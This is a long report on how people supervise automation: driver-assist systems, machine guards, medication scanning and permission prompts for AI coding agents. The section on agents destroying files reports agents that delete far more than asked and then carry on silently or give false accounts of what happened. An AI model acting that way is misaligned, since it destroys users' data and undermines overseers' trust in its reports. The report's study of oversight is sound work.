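Fatigue isn't the whole explanation. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI assistant through one simulated day with only 18 actions, too few to wear anyone out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues report in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the assistant overstepped. The participants may not have recognised the problem or may not have minded it.

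Some prompts leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary command that builds a program. If the project includes a malicious component, the command may also read the user's secret login key, but the prompt shows only the build command. A user who reads every word before approving has done what the safeguard requires but is no safer, so this case is closer to the missing barcode than to the driver who reads email at the wheel.

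### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Drivers new to Autopilot took their hands off the wheel more as the weeks passed. Claude Code users also loosen their control with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
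| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, while beginners check each action beforehand.

The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. Interrupting is also better evidence of attention than nudging a steering wheel, because nothing prompts the user to do it. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with safety, so a user who steers the work closely could still overlook a dangerous command. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent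 was slow, stuck or doing too much.

More automatic approval could also be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If an agent improves and its users supervise it less, their trust may be as well calibrated as before. Anthropic even argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. But this claim is about completing tasks, and an agent can delete something important while completing one.

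Some users go against the published advice. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) warns that the setting that skips permission checks, which has "dangerously" in its name, can be destructive and "should not be used outside of isolated environments". By August 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of those sessions presumably ran in isolated environments, so the share that went against the advice is probably lower.

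Usage records can't show whether these users trust the agent or are tired of clicking. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Some set limits in advance, some watched the agent work and some reviewed the result afterwards. How closely they supervised it depended on trust, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and what could go wrong. Time pressure was also one of the main reasons for bypassing machine guards. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

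### Reviewing code that agents write

Many software projects have a second check, in which a person reviews a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed changes written by AI agents, mostly in 2025. They split each person's reviews into an early and a late period.

Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

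Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who came to approve more also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a change has little to comment on. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study has no direct measure of whether their code improved.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time and found that experience mattered more, though the two are difficult to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes. The time between a proposal and its review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and some of these reviewers may have been overloaded.

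*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments from the same collection of reviews. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little to measure. The paper suggests that the change in approvals may also be too small to produce a visible change in language. People approve more of the agents' code as they gain experience, but it isn't clear that they are wrong to do so.

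### When agents destroy files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and harm was confirmed in 158 of them. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" also stands for the home folder. Another agent was asked to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

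Zhong and colleagues say that frequent prompts often lead users to approve everything blindly or let the agent run unchecked. But careless approval is at most part of the explanation for the problems in the 290 reports. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 of them, and failures of the surrounding software, which is supposed to block harmful actions, contributed to 218. The reports cover 13 agents, and 83 describe a weakness that hadn't yet harmed anyone. Like crash reports, they can't show how much careless approval raises the risk.

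Where the reports show when the user became aware of the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. Where the outcome is known, 40% of the harm was permanent, including 23% in which the user lost everything affected. Watching an agent and interrupting it may therefore protect users less than they expect, because noticing a deletion at once helps only if there is a copy. The 83% is also probably too high for agents in general, because someone who never notices a problem doesn't report it. Security researchers, not the affected users, reported the cases in which the user remained unaware, and these typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys.

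Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them what happened. In 68% of the cases where its reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account.

### Who gets hurt, and what compliance costs

The four settings differ in ways that affect both the temptation to break a rule and the chance of learning from it.

| Rule | Who mainly bears the harm | How soon an error shows | What following the rule costs |
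|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise a partly automated car | The driver and other road users | At once in a crash, but small errors may go unnoticed | Boredom, and time for other things |
| Keep machine guards in place | The operator and co-workers | At once, as an injury | Time, output and sometimes a view of the work |
| Scan the patient and the medicine | The patient | Perhaps late or never | The nurse's time and sometimes the patient's sleep |
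| Read permission prompts | The user, their employer and their customers | Usually at once for deletions, perhaps never for leaks | Constant interruptions |

People don't reliably follow a safety rule even when they would be the ones to get hurt. The insurers estimated that machine operators or their colleagues had bypassed the guards on more than a quarter of machines, even though the operators were risking their own hands. A permanently bypassed guard also endangers the next person to use the machine. In 2006, 5% of operators didn't know that someone had bypassed the guard on their machine, so they couldn't have chosen to take the risk.

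How much a rule interferes with work seems to matter more. Workers bypass light barriers less often than doors, and nurses skip scans that would wake a patient. Programmers also have a strong incentive. Anthropic reports that users at businesses that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, although those teams may already have been more productive. When a rule interferes that much, people can break it without feeling especially safe.

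Checking afterwards is a reasonable substitute for approving each step when errors are visible and easy to undo, as they often are in software. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a nurse can't take back an injection and an operator can't undo an injury. Some actions by software agents are also irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions made up 0.8% of those agents took through its public service, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session.

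## Tests of warnings, training and feedback

Many people who break a safety rule have already had a warning. The driver who died near Williston received seven warnings on his last trip. Researchers have studied where warnings fail and tested whether training and feedback make people rely on machines more sensibly.

### The steps a warning must pass

Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe a model in which a person who receives a warning has to notice it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act on it. Motivation depends largely on whether complying seems worth the effort. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), who applied the model to workplaces, point out that a failure at any step can stop the process.

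People described in earlier sections failed at different steps:

| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | A software tester approves a dangerous command without reading the prompt |
| Understanding | A driver thinks that Autopilot makes the car autonomous |
| Believing | R055 knows the rule but looks away because the road is a "controlled environment" |
| Judging it worth the effort | A driver texts without considering it safe |

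An experienced user who understands a warning but dismisses it has usually failed at one of the last two steps. Explaining the rule more clearly wouldn't help R055, who accepted it in general but didn't believe it mattered on a straight, open highway. It also wouldn't help the driver who texts but doesn't consider it safe, because that driver may believe the warning and still want to answer the message.

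Whether people obey a warning can depend heavily on how much effort it takes. In a 1987 experiment, Wogalter and colleagues put a sign on a door telling people it was broken. Nearly everyone obeyed when another door was beside it, but almost nobody did when the other door was much further away. Visual Expert, a website about human factors, complains that research on warnings deals more with colour and shape than with people's goals.

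Wogalter and colleagues report that people who are familiar with a product see less danger in it and are less likely to notice its warnings or comply with them. Someone who stops believing a warning may therefore soon stop seeing it. Changing the warning's appearance can help. When researchers rotated several warnings on alcohol labels, people learned more about the hazards than from a single label, though this doesn't show that anyone drank less.

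Few studies measure whether people comply with warnings, because such tests can be expensive or dangerous. Computer security is an exception, since researchers can stage a harmless attack. Communications of the ACM describes how Serge Egelman used Wogalter's model to study security warnings. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent people fake emails that linked to fraudulent websites. Some web browsers showed a warning that blocked the page until the person chose what to do, and 79% of the people who saw these warnings heeded them. Another browser showed a warning without interrupting, and only one person heeded it.

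### Why most alarms are false

When a hazard is rare, even a good alarm gives mostly false warnings. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 moments of driving, and an alarm detects 95% of hazards but also sounds in 5% of the moments without one. About 98% of its warnings will be false.

In 100,000 moments there are 100 hazards, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds in 5% of the other 99,900 moments, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1 in 54, are real.

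In general, if p is the chance of a hazard, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

Better detection barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the alarm caught every hazard, it would be right only 1 in 51 times it sounded. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more, but the simplest way to do that is to make the alarm less sensitive, which causes it to miss more hazards. The table shows this trade-off for a single sensor, assuming that its readings follow bell curves of the same width with and without a hazard.

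| Setting | False-alarm rate | Hazards detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5% | 95% | 1 in 54 |
| Less sensitive | 0.5% | 76% | 1 in 8 |
| Least sensitive | 0.1% | 58% | 1 in 3 |

Ford faced a similar choice with BlueCruise. It accepted that the cruise control would ignore some stopped cars so that it wouldn't brake for signs and bridges.

Whether a user should ignore an alarm that is wrong 53 times out of 54 depends on how much effort and risk responding involves. The alarm raises the chance of a hazard from 0.1% to 1.9%. On a highway, it is worth looking up 54 times to catch one hazard, but not braking hard 54 times.

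A driver who looks up only when the alarm sounds has no protection against the 5% of hazards that it misses. Drivers may be tempted to relax when the alarm is silent because the chance of a hazard then falls to about 1 in 19,000.

A permission prompt before every command is an extreme case of a warning that gives false alarms, because it appears whether or not the command is harmful. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are false alarms.

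### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, such as braking at a collision alarm. Reliance means relaxing when it doesn't, like the Australian driver who took an unlit blind-spot indicator to mean that the lane was clear.

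*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested the expectation that false alarms would reduce compliance and missed hazards would reduce reliance. In the experiment, 32 students did a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an imperfect alarm to help with the monitoring. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, as expected, but false alarms affected both and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

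This may be because people can hardly overlook a false alarm, whereas those who rely on an alarm's silence may never find out what it missed. That would also make misses more dangerous outside the laboratory, because users would have less chance to learn from them.

False alarms don't always make people ignore real ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of aircraft getting too close. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers often acted before the alert because they were already watching the aircraft, whereas a driver reading a phone isn't watching the road.

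Drivers new to Autopilot also kept responding to its reminders, which required only a nudge of the wheel, even as they let go of the wheel more. A high response rate therefore doesn't rule out growing reliance on the alert.

### Training people with failures

If missed hazards make people check more, trainers could include some on purpose. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the alarm failed for some participants, while the researchers only told the others that failures might occur.

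The participants who had experienced missed alarms were less complacent about the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors (overlooking a fault because the aid gave no alarm). But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and made about as many commission errors (following wrong advice).

This change in behaviour fits Meyer's distinction, because experiencing misses made people rely less on the aid's silence without making them more sceptical of its messages. The study had only 24 participants, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest effect on commission errors. Still, it suggests that people learn about the particular kind of failure they experience. A driver who has seen a car miss an obstacle in a simulator may watch for obstacles but still trust the car's steering.

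Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that a failure affected people more than a period of trouble-free use did. They also suggest three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't check all the relevant information, some discount information that contradicts the aid, and some look at that information without taking it in. The third resembles what may have happened on Victor's test track, where drivers hit an object they were looking at. Telling such people to check more carefully may not help, since they have already looked.

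It is less clear how long the effect of a failure lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They also found that failures had the stronger effects, but they studied a laboratory task, and a driver may go months between failures. Walter Huang texted a friend about his near miss with the highway barrier and was playing a game at the wheel later that week.

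Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic about training. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, their term for the tendency behind both omission and commission errors. Bahner and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because training can reduce omission errors without preventing them all. The control group in Bahner's study was told that failures might occur, and did worse than participants who had experienced failures.

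### Showing what the system is unsure about

A display of a system's uncertainty could warn users before a failure instead of teaching them afterwards. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested one in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. They had 59 Swedish drivers ride through snow in a simulated automated car. Only one of the two groups saw a continuous indication of how well the car could cope.

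On average, the drivers with the display took over faster when they needed to and rated their trust in the car lower. They also spent more time looking away from the road, although one might expect the opposite from their lower trust ratings.

Helldin and colleagues saw this as a benefit, since the drivers could do other things without a loss of safety. That is reasonable if the display warns the driver whenever the car is about to have trouble. But a car can also be wrong without giving any sign, as at Mountain View. A driver who looks away until the display changes is relying on it in Meyer's sense, and would be unprepared for a failure it doesn't show.

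Information about reliability can also increase reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Wang and co-workers of a device that helps soldiers identify targets. People who knew how reliable the device was trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. This could be an improvement if they had previously trusted it too little, so judging a rise or fall in reliance requires knowing how good the system is.

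Displays also don't help people who can't interpret them. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports a test in which 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. Half first received a short introduction to the icons on the instrument display. The introduction helped them recognise when the car had stopped keeping itself in the lane, but they often couldn't explain why it had stopped. With or without the introduction, most volunteers struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. This misunderstanding is dangerous because the driver may have to brake.

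### Prompts and explanations

A constant display is easy to ignore, so some researchers have tried prompting people only when they seem to trust a system too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 116 people to inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. Participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or inspect the roads themselves, and the automatic inspection became less reliable in some weather. When someone's choices suggested overtrust, the software showed them a cue to reconsider.

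In an experiment with a drone, simple cues significantly improved people's choices during periods of overtrust. The researchers recorded whether people used the automation, which is better evidence than a rating. However, they also controlled the drone's reliability, so the software could detect when relying on the drone was a mistake. In a real car, the most dangerous failures are those the car doesn't detect, so this kind of cue wouldn't appear.

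Explaining the machine's advice is a more common approach, but it can increase overtrust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI system's recommendations on several tasks, with or without explanations. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations may work partly by making advice look well founded, even when it is wrong.

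Making people think before they accept an AI's advice seems to work better than ordinary explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared such explanations with designs that, for example, asked people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose a design by customer ratings would tend to pick a less effective one.

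Robots can also tell users about their limits, but there is little evidence that this helps. Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, had people play a guessing game with a small robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot first showed its competence, later told the player about its weaknesses, then turned against the player and finally apologised. Trust ratings fell after the bad behaviour and recovered after the apology.

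Technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants in the analysis. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of admitting weaknesses from the effect of spending longer with the robot. When the robot turned against the players, they rated it as less moral, but their ratings of its performance didn't change significantly. Trust in a machine's intentions has little to do with whether a car can detect a stopped truck. The study also measured only ratings, not whether anyone relied on the robot differently.

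### Confirm, undo or automate fully

Designers can also change when the user has to make a decision. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. In the first, the user confirmed each record before the system saved it. The second saved the record and offered an undo button. The third started the recognition itself and saved the record with no routine way to undo it.

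Participants in You and Zhou's study tried each version on a dose taken on time, a late or missed dose and a wrong medicine, using empty containers or placebos. The researchers collected 53 questionnaires, but only 32 people completed all three versions, and some ratings come from 27 people. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| | Confirm first | Undo afterwards | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
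| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

People clearly disliked full automation, even though they found it the least disruptive. The other two options ranked much closer together, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

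These ratings can't show which version is safest, because the researchers kept the recognition process the same and didn't test whether people noticed its mistakes. Participants found confirmation reassuring, but Anthropic's testers had to confirm each command too, and most approved the dangerous one. An undo button also helps only if the user notices the mistake in time. Once someone has swallowed a pill, the button can only correct the record.

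Some people also need more help than the average preference suggests. Five of the 11 older adults You and Zhou interviewed preferred full automation. Some had poor memory or found small buttons difficult, and repeated confirmation gave them another chance to make mistakes. The researchers suggest letting the system handle routine steps while asking for confirmation of rare and serious ones, such as a change of prescription. This would also mean fewer prompts, each more likely to matter.

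### Names that contradict the warning

A warning competes with a company's other messages to customers, including the product's name. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for IIHS. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five names for Level 2 systems, without mentioning the brand or describing what the system did.

According to IIHS, 48% of survey respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", and no other system name exceeded 33%. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other names. "Autopilot" also had the highest figure for every other activity in the survey.

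One of the other names belonged to Super Cruise, a system that allows hands-free driving. People were therefore more likely to think hands-free driving was safe with a system that prohibited it than with Super Cruise.

Since interviewers assigned the names at random, differences between the drivers can't explain the result. But Autopilot was already famous, and some people may have been recalling news stories or videos rather than reacting to the name itself. Few of the drivers had used a Level 2 system, so the survey mainly shows what a name suggests to people without that experience. Most of the Tesla owners interviewed in 2022 knew that Autopilot required them to keep their hands on the wheel, and many took them off anyway. Renaming the system might help new buyers but would do little for owners who already know the rule.

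For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety put 90 people in a car and gave them one of two introductions to the same system. Half heard it was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training about its capabilities and convenience. The others heard it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that put more emphasis on its limits and the driver's responsibility.

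The AutonoDrive group showed more confidence in the system while driving. Because the name and the training changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It suggests that a salesperson's description can counteract some of what the manual teaches, and that carmakers could reduce overconfidence at little cost by describing the system's limits first.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to The Drive, the DMV's complaint argued that Tesla's disclaimers contradicted the names and did not remedy the violation.

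An administrative judge agreed that the terms were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

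Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It has sued to overturn the finding, arguing that it unfairly portrays the company as a fraud (heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In a separate case in October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

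The DMV's case was about what Tesla told buyers, so its outcome doesn't show that the names caused anyone to drive less carefully. Researchers could look for evidence of this by comparing Californians who bought their cars before and after the change, using the cars' records of hands-off driving and attention reminders. They would have to account for software updates over the same period.

### Rewriting a vague warning

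Wogalter and colleagues recommend that a warning contain a signal word such as "Warning", a description of the hazard, the consequences and an instruction. Many warnings for automated systems leave out most of this. The two warnings below are an illustration and don't come from any manufacturer. The first is vague:

> Always pay attention. The system may not respond to all objects in all conditions.

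A driver can agree with a warning to pay attention and still learn nothing from it, because it doesn't identify an object that the car will miss. A driver who glances at the road every few seconds may also feel that they are already paying attention.

The second uses the limit that investigators found in Ford's cruise control:

> **WARNING:** At highway speeds, cruise control may not slow down for a stopped vehicle. Your car could hit it at full speed. Keep watching the road, and brake as soon as you see a vehicle that isn't moving.

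The first sentence gives the limit, the second describes the failure and the third tells the driver what to do. The new version also corrects the false belief that a car that slows for moving traffic will always slow for stopped traffic.

Wogalter and colleagues found that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and place, so the manual is a poor place for a cruise control warning. The car could show the warning when the driver first sets the cruise control to a highway speed. If it appeared on every highway trip, it would soon become familiar enough to ignore.

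To test the new wording, researchers could show each version to a different group of drivers and bring them back to a simulator a month later. The vehicle ahead would swerve around a stopped car, and the researchers would measure how soon each driver braked. Asking the drivers which warning they preferred wouldn't show which one led them to brake sooner.

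## Enforced limits: monitoring, lockouts and restricted areas

Even if 90% of drivers get through each of the four steps from noticing a warning to acting on it, only 66% get through all four. Safety engineers therefore rank ways to control a hazard, using what is known in workplace safety as the hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by blocking access to it. Warnings and training rank lower because they depend on what people do.

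Blocking unsafe use works even on people who never read the manual, but users can bypass a block, as factory workers do with machine guards that get in their way. A block therefore has to cause careful users very little inconvenience.

Carmakers could remove the hazard of partial automation only by not selling it, or by improving it until nobody had to supervise it. Otherwise, they can restrict where it runs, monitor the driver, slow the car down or lock the driver out of the automation.

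### Refusing to run

A car can block its automation from switching on outside its operational design domain, provided it can detect that it is outside. It can compare its position with a map of approved roads, look for lane markings and check its speed. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's requirements for Level 2 systems, makes such checks a condition of approval. The system may start assisting only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the car can monitor the driver, and the system has not detected that it is outside its limits. If it later detects that it has left its limits, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can control.

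Using map data to restrict Autopilot to the roads it was meant for might have prevented the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, which happened on highways with side roads. It wouldn't have saved Walter Huang, who died on the kind of highway Autopilot was meant for.

Temporary conditions are harder to detect, since a map doesn't show fog or low sun. Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer must document any limit the car can't detect and explain to the approval authority why this doesn't make the system unsafe. In the United States, NHTSA is examining whether Full Self-Driving can recognise poor visibility and warn the driver in time. The inquiry covers about 3.2 million Teslas and nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026). Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA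 has also asked Tesla to justify changing its degraded-vision alert from red to yellow and removing the chime in 2024.

A driver who follows the rules loses little from a restricted area if the map is accurate. If the map is out of date, they can't use the system on a suitable road. They may also have to take over at short notice when the car reaches the edge of the area.

The equivalent for an AI agent is an isolated environment, where a mistaken command can't reach the user's other files. The user doesn't have to recognise the dangerous command, but the agent also can't do any job that needs those files.

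### Watching the driver

Steering-wheel sensors detect hands, and cabin cameras estimate where the driver is looking. The table lists the deadlines for a car to respond under the 2024 UN text, next to the standards IIHS uses to rate cars. All times start when the driver stops paying attention.

| Response | UN, eyes off the road | UN, hands off the wheel | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver's eyes are on the road | 10 seconds |
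| Stronger alert | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Car starts to slow down or stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds | 35 seconds |

At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about a third of a mile in 18 seconds and more than half a mile in 35. These deadlines are too long to prevent a crash like Huang's. They can help only by discouraging drivers from looking away or, if a driver has fallen asleep, by stopping the car before it hits something.

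Cameras can't detect what a driver is thinking about. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that monitoring systems can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", the problem Victor and colleagues found on their test track.

Cameras can also miss distracted drivers who keep glancing at the road. In the San Antonio crash, a brief glance at the road reset the timer in Ford's system. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away from the road but lets them choose the method. It also allows a system to treat a distraction as over once the driver has looked at the road for 0.2 seconds, although manufacturers must require a longer look if the situation calls for it.

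Monitoring reduces attentive drivers' privacy somewhat and subjects them to some false alarms. A driver who is watching the road may still have to touch the wheel every few seconds. Looking at the instrument panel for too long can also set off an alert, because the UN regulation doesn't count the panel as part of the road scene.

### Slowing down and locking out

Slowing the car is meant for drivers who don't react to alerts at all, perhaps because they are asleep or ill. It doesn't stop drivers from responding to each alert and then looking away again. It hardly inconveniences an attentive driver unless it happens by mistake, but a car that stops in a traffic lane is a hazard. The UN regulation therefore requires a car that can propose or start its own lane changes to be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a highway, when possible and safe.

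A lockout stops a driver from using the system, based on their record of ignored alerts. The UN regulation requires one at least when the car has had to start stopping for an unresponsive driver more than once. This minimum is lenient, and the lockout lasts only until the driver next starts the car, so a driver may be able to clear it by pulling over and restarting.

Lockouts also don't affect drivers who respond just in time, which may be why the month-long Autopilot study recorded only 16 lockouts among 3,858 reminders. An attentive driver can lose access to the system if the sensor fails to register a light touch. Losing access matters more on a long drive at night than on a short commute.

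### The 2024 safeguard ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded group that has rated crash protection in cars for decades, published its first ratings of safeguards for partial automation in March 2024. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that, of 14 systems from nine manufacturers, only Lexus's Teammate was rated acceptable. Two were rated marginal, 11 poor and none good.

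Engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also held a foam block the size of a phone. Each system should have refused to start under these conditions, or alerted the driver if it was already on.

| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met them all |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect a covered camera, a hidden face, eyes off the road and hands that are off the wheel or busy | None |
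| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedures | Slow down within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
| Safety features | Require seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention | 3 of 14 |

IIHS also checked whether the driver had to start or confirm lane changes, whether the car moved off by itself after a long stop, and whether steering within the lane switched the system off. Cars did best in these areas.

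Half of the systems didn't give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action when the driver never responded. Several failures involved the car's other safety equipment. For example, Volvo's Pilot Assist switched off without an alert when the driver unbuckled. This enforces the seat-belt rule dangerously, because the driver may not realise that the car has stopped steering.

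Ford's results show how much the choice of test matters. BlueCruise was rated poor overall, though it met all the requirements for reminders and came close to meeting those for monitoring. It detected a covered camera at once but did not detect that the driver's hands were busy, which may have mattered in the Philadelphia crash. The requirements for reminders concern a driver who looks away continuously. The San Antonio driver kept glancing back at the road, so a car could meet those requirements and still fail to alert a driver like that.

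Krisher (2024), in *Tesla rated 'poor' in automated driving safety test*, reports that Ford disagreed with the ratings and that BMW's own tests had shown no clear advantage in using a camera with its hands-on system. BMW has a reasonable point, since a hands-on system can check that drivers are holding the wheel, but they can do that while reading, as R007 complained. BMW's results would be more persuasive if outsiders could examine them.

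The ratings measure how cars respond when engineers test them, and it's still unproven that drivers of better-rated cars pay more attention or crash less. The ratings are also old, and IIHS doesn't appear to have published a second round. It expected rapid improvement, partly because every area had at least one system that did well and some faults needed only a software update. It tested both Tesla systems with software from before the company's 2023 recall.

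### Letting drivers steer

An enforced limit can discourage sensible driving. Some systems stop steering whenever the driver turns the wheel, so a driver who moves over to give a truck more room loses the automation. Cooperative systems stay on while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while General Motors' and Tesla's were not. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a car of their own brand. One showed an empty road. In another, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in a third, it passed a pickup and trailer that had been weaving.

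| Owners of cooperative systems, compared with other owners | Empty road | Steady pickup | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Would keep their hands off the wheel | About the same | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences. A fall of 40% could mean a drop from 50% of owners to 30%, or from 5% to 3%.

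Each group included one brand that allowed hands-free driving and one that required hands on the wheel, so differences in that rule alone can't easily explain the difference between the groups. The two groups also gave similar answers about what they did with their hands on the empty road. But with only two brands in each group, other features of the cars or their owners could still explain it.

Most owners thought their system was cooperative, whether or not it was. Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people may become reluctant to steer because switching the system back on is a nuisance. If so, the design changes drivers' habits even when they don't understand it. That is promising for a safeguard, because it wouldn't depend on training.

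The owners only predicted what they would do, which is an obvious weakness. Someone watching a video of a weaving trailer isn't distracted by a phone and can't be surprised, as a driver might be. Researchers could check the predictions by recording when drivers of each kind of car touch the wheel as they pass trucks.

Crash records give some independent support. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 111 crashes in which a Tesla driver had apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA examined 55 of these in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. NHTSA also argues that a system that resists the driver's steering and then shuts off can discourage the driver from staying involved. The UN regulation allows cars to accept small steering corrections but doesn't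 require them to.

### The 2023 Tesla recall

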